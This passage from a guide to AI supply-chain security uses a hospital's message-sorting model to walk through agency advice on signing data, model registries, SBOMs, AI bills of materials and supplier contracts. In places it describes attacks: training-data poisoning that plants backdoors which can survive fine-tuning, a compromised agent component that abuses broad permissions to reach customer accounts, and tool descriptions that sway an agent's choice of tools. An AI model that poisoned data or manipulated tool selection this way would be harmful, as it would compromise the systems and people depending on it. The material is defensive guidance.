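|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trusted sources, quarantine and testing, hash checks at download, signatures, and a ledger of changes | Hash lists, a hash tree with a signed root, and a signed ledger | The signed root for each training run, the ledger, and the test report from quarantine |
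| Model | Safe file formats, integrity checks, inspection in a separate zone, performance tests, and a registry of approved versions | Safetensors files, an OMS signature, a pinned revision, and the hospital's own signature after testing | The registry entry, with the hash of the manifest, the signer and the test results |
| Software | Checksums, signatures or provenance, malware scans, an SBOM, and minimal permissions | A lockfile with hashes, attestation checks, and a package mirror | The lockfile, the SBOM for each release, and the mirror's approval and download logs |
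| Infrastructure | Zero trust, secure enclaves, logging, separate management networks, and two-person control over access to model weights | Confidential virtual machines, remote attestation, and short-lived identities for each job | The attestation record for each training run, and the access logs |
| Hardware | Signed drivers and firmware, and verified boot | Verified boot, and the GPU's own attestation | Boot measurements and GPU reports from the rented machines |
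| Third-party services | Vendor assessments, incident reports, and security terms in contracts | Mostly contracts, because a remote service gives the hospital no file to check | The contract, audit reports, and a list of reported incidents |
| AI agents | A list of approved tools and versions, a registry of outside components, and logs of tool use | A dated package snapshot, and a sandbox with a list of permitted connections | The approved list, and the agent's logs |

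The NSA and its 2024 co-authors also advise organizations to archive every release of a model with its hash. Organizations that encrypt the copies should store the keys separately in a secure vault, so that an intruder can't get both from the same place. The agencies recommend being able to return quickly to the last version known to work. For the hospital, this means keeping the previous approved model ready on its servers in case a new one starts marking urgent messages as routine.

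The agencies trust agents least of all the components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organizations to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The hospital's model isn't an agent, because it reads a message and returns a label. If the hospital let it book appointments, it would become one, and using it would go against the advice.

The document describes a similar case, in which an agent sorts customer support tickets. The company added a scheduling component from another supplier and gave it broad access when the system starts. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent to reach customer accounts, because the system doesn't recheck permissions for each request. Outside tools can also mislead an agent through their descriptions, since agents tend to choose tools that are described persuasively. The agencies therefore recommend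 writing all tool descriptions in one standard, neutral format.

### The firmest requests

Much of the advice is to "consider" a measure or use it "where possible". The requests below are more specific, and nearly all come from the 2025 data guidance.

| Subject | Wording | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Type of signature | "Adopt quantum-resistant digital signature standards" for datasets used in training, fine-tuning and other steps that change a model's parameters | 2025 data guidance |
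| Changes to data | "any subsequent data revisions should be signed by the person who made the change" | 2025 data guidance |
| Record of changes | A signed database that keeps "an immutable, append-only ledger of data changes" | 2025 data guidance |
| Processing | "Provide secure enclaves for data processing" | 2025 data guidance |
| Approved models | "Maintain a model registry of specific model versions" that the organization has verified, tested and approved | 2026 supply chain guidance |
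| Suppliers | Data users "should strongly consider requiring a formal certification" that suppliers' systems "are free from known compromised data" | 2025 data guidance |

The request for quantum-resistant signatures covers only data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend signatures for models and software without naming a type. The hospital can meet the request for its own data without waiting for Sigstore to change, because it both makes and checks those signatures. It could sign the root of its dataset and each ledger entry with ML-DSA.

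Signing every revision gets harder when a program makes the changes. Suppose an engineer runs a script that removes phone numbers from all 60,000 of the hospital's own messages. Instead of signing each new version, the engineer could save space by signing the root of one hash tree over all of them. The agencies don't say whether one signature for a whole batch is enough. It should be, since it covers every new version and identifies the person responsible.

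Later in the same document, the agencies soften their request for a ledger. They want an append-only database "where feasible" and accept that organizations may need to delete old material. The hospital needs this exception when a patient asks it to delete a message.

The agencies asked for secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, before researchers published physical attacks on them in the autumn of 2025. In the 2026 supply chain guidance, they don't repeat the request, and for hardware they ask only for established measures such as verified boot and signed firmware. A hospital that wants to protect patient messages from its cloud company still has good reason to use enclaves, but it should also check where the machines are.

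A registry of approved models can be a simple table that lists each model's name, its exact revision, the hash of its signed manifest, the test results, the person who approved it and the date. The agencies ask for new tests before each version is approved. The registry has no effect unless the hospital signs only registered models and its servers refuse the rest.

### What a supplier can certify

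The 2025 data guidance recommends that developers of foundation models, which are large models that others build on, certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. It also recommends that those who compile datasets certify, to the best of their ability, that the data "contains no malicious or inaccurate material" when they publish it.

No one who collects web text at scale could confidently make the stronger promise. The NSA and its partner agencies acknowledge this, calling the filtering of such data "a best-effort endeavor" for which they can't yet prescribe precise methods. Experiments by Souly and colleagues support their caution, since a filter that misses a few hundred poisoned documents may let through enough to create a backdoor.

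Suppliers can keep the promise about known compromised data, but it reveals little about whether their data is clean. A supplier that has never searched its data can sign truthfully, and so can a careful supplier whose filter missed poisoned data, because neither knows of any compromise.

A certificate still gives the hospital a written statement to rely on in a dispute if the supplier knew about poisoned data and hid it. Suppliers that expect to sign one also have a reason to keep records of their sources. The certificate is more useful if the supplier also promises to tell the hospital about problems it discovers later, since researchers may find poisoned data years after a model's release.

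Evidence about the filtering would be more informative than a certificate. The agencies suggest that developers ideally describe their filtering methods and provide test results. For example, a supplier could plant 1,000 harmless test documents in a copy of its data and report how many the filter caught. The result wouldn't show how well the filter handles an attacker's cleverest documents, but the hospital could use it to compare suppliers.

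The agencies advise caution with models that come without such assurances. This affects the hospital because it downloaded its model for free and has no contract with the developer. It can't make a developer sign a certificate, but it can choose one that documents its data sources.

### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It is most useful when a component is found to be unsafe. After the attack on LiteLLM, an organization with an SBOM for each of its programs could have searched the SBOMs for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 instead of inspecting every machine.

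The US government published the minimum contents of an SBOM in 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced that list in July, with the NSA among its 17 co-authoring organizations. There are now 17 data fields, ten of them new. Eight fields describe each component. For the transformers library in the hospital's program, they might look like this (the version and hash are invented):

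| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | transformers |
| Producer | Hugging Face |
| Version | 5.2.0 |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/transformers@5.2.0 |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Hash value | 7b1e94… |
| License | Apache-2.0 |
| Dependency relationship | The hospital's message-sorting program includes this component |

The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself. They record its author, version and date, the author's signature, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and whether the tool ran before, during or after the build. The stage matters because an SBOM made from source code can differ from one made by examining the finished program.

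SPDX and CycloneDX are the most widely used formats for software bills of materials. CISA and its co-authors advise organizations to accept either, and they removed a third format, SWID tags, from the 2021 list because few people use it.

The 2021 version required the list to include only the components that a program uses directly. The new one also requires the components of those components, at every level. For a program that used axios during the attack, an SBOM of direct dependencies would have listed axios but not plain-crypto-js, the package that contained the malicious code.

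If the author leaves a field empty, the SBOM should state whether the author doesn't know the information or is withholding it. This helps a hospital decide whom to ask for the missing details.

### Signing an SBOM and tying it to a file

A list of components proves little if anyone can edit it or attach it to a different program. A supplier and the hospital can prevent both as follows:

1. The supplier's build tool records each component and its hash as it builds the program.
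2. The supplier hashes the finished program and enters this hash in the SBOM as the hash of the main component.
3. The supplier signs the SBOM. It can also put the SBOM inside an in-toto attestation, whose subject is the program's hash.
4. The hospital verifies the signature and checks that it comes from the expected supplier.
5. The hospital hashes its own copy of the program and compares the result with the hash in the SBOM.
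6. A scanner compares the listed components with security advisories, now and whenever new ones appear.

If somebody attaches the SBOM of a clean version to a malicious program, the hashes in step 5 won't match. But the signature doesn't establish that the list is complete. CISA and its co-authors leave accuracy and completeness out of the minimum elements, and suggest looking for unlisted components with tools that analyze the finished program. This check would be worthwhile for the hospital's most important software, because a build tool can miss code that a developer copied in by hand.

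The advice on signature algorithms is inconsistent. The 2025 data guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures. The SBOM document, which the NSA also co-wrote, advises SBOM authors to use an algorithm approved by a relevant authority and gives NIST's *Digital Signature Standard* as one example. None of the methods in that standard is quantum-resistant. An SBOM is out of date after the next release, so the risk is small unless the hospital keeps it as evidence for many years.

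### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, so even a complete and correct one for the hospital's system might not mention the model or its training data. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA as saying in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their data.

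The most detailed official description comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which CISA took part but the NSA did not. Its guidance, from May, groups the contents into seven clusters and comes on top of the ordinary SBOM fields. For the hospital's fine-tuned model, the entries could include:

| Cluster | Possible entries for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The hospital as author, its signature, the date, and the format |
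| System | Patient messages as input, an urgency label as output, health care as the area of use, and the path of a message between servers |
| Models | Name, version and license, the base model it came from, both producers, and the hash of the model |
| Datasets | 60,000 hospital messages and 40,000 public questions, with the signed root of the hash tree |
| Infrastructure | The GPU servers and the software that runs the model |
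| Security | Access controls, and references to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | The share of urgent messages that the model marks as routine, and how often the service is down |

The working group allows the model's hash to cover the weights, the model file or other related files. The hospital should enter the hash of its OMS manifest, which covers the tokenizer and every other file in the folder.

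The hospital can check only part of an AIBOM. It can hash the model and compare the result with the hash listed there, and it can test a claim about the base model by comparing weights, with the error rates that Cisco found. It has no comparable way to check the list of datasets, so a customer would probably not catch a developer who left out an embarrassing or poisoned source.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the working group calls an SBOM for AI "not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure, and wants organizations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. That works well for packages, which have public advisories with exact version numbers. Poisoned models and datasets rarely have advisories, so for them the SBOM will mostly help after a developer or researcher announces a problem.

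### Gaps in the advice

Integrity checks miss changes made before publication, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners look ahead to methods that they describe as still in development, which would track every change since the data's creation. Even full tracking would mostly help investigators afterward, because a record of an addition doesn't show whether the person who made it was honest.

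The guidance recommends reproducible builds for models, in which a developer publishes the components and instructions so that users can create the model themselves and confirm the result with a checksum. Training doesn't give the same weights twice, so the checksums wouldn't match. The approach could work for simple steps after training, such as converting weights from one file format to another.

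The guidance also suggests fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of a model) or compressing models to disrupt malware or backdoors hidden in the weights. These steps may destroy malware that depends on exact weight values, but backdoors can survive fine-tuning. The hospital should verify the developer's signature before making these changes, then sign the modified model itself.

For software, the guidance lists checksums, signatures, provenance tracking, reproducible builds, malware scans and other tests. It doesn't mention mirrored package sources, lockfiles or cooldowns. This omission is significant because hash pinning or a static mirror would have stopped all four package attacks described earlier if the hospital had had either in place beforehand.

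The omission may only reflect the document's scope, since it focuses on what is specific to AI and refers readers to general advice for the rest. The NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* page lists separate recommendations on software supply chain risks from December 2023. But an engineer who read only the AI documents could follow all their software advice and still let every machine install new releases directly from PyPI.

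For other components, the agencies recommend that organizations quarantine outside data on isolated systems, inspect imported models in a separate zone, and restrict agents to approved versions of tools. Applying the same approach to Python packages would give the hospital a pre-mirrored source with an intake check.

### Where the requests are binding

None of the four documents creates a legal duty, and neither do the lists of SBOM contents. The CISA document says that it adds no new requirements, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its own elements as "not mandatory". Some of the same measures are obligatory for certain organizations under other rules:

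- **National security systems.** Operators must move to the algorithms in CNSA 2.0, including its quantum-resistant signatures. The suite determines which algorithms they use when they sign, but doesn't oblige them to sign their training data.
- **Defense contracts.** Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, will need bills of materials that document components throughout the supply chain.
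- **Products sold in the European Union.** The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Act contains duties parallel to the G7 advice, which will bind companies once they take effect.

A hospital can make the advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* recommends using the 2026 supply chain guidance to prepare questions and requirements for vendors. The guidance gives a key question for each risk, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" A vendor that can answer only in general terms probably has no registry or signatures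 to show.

The guidance also suggests contract terms, including limits on training with the customer's data, audit rights, and a clear division of responsibilities. In its contract with the company that filters the model's replies, the hospital could require that the company:

- doesn't train its own models on patient messages;
- reports security incidents within a fixed time;
- announces any change of model before it takes effect;
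- provides a signed SBOM in SPDX or CycloneDX format;
- lets an auditor inspect its records once a year.

Online services change constantly, and CISA and its co-authors warn that sending a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer. They mention that a provider could instead offer snapshots through an interface that customers can query. Under the SBOM term, the hospital could ask for a current list on request and for old lists to remain available, so that it can look up what was running on a given day.

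Contracts cover only the suppliers the hospital pays, such as the cloud company and the firm that labels messages. Volunteers maintain many of its packages, and the developer of its free model owes it nothing beyond what the license requires. For those components, the hospital has to produce the evidence itself by keeping its own hashes, test results and approvals.
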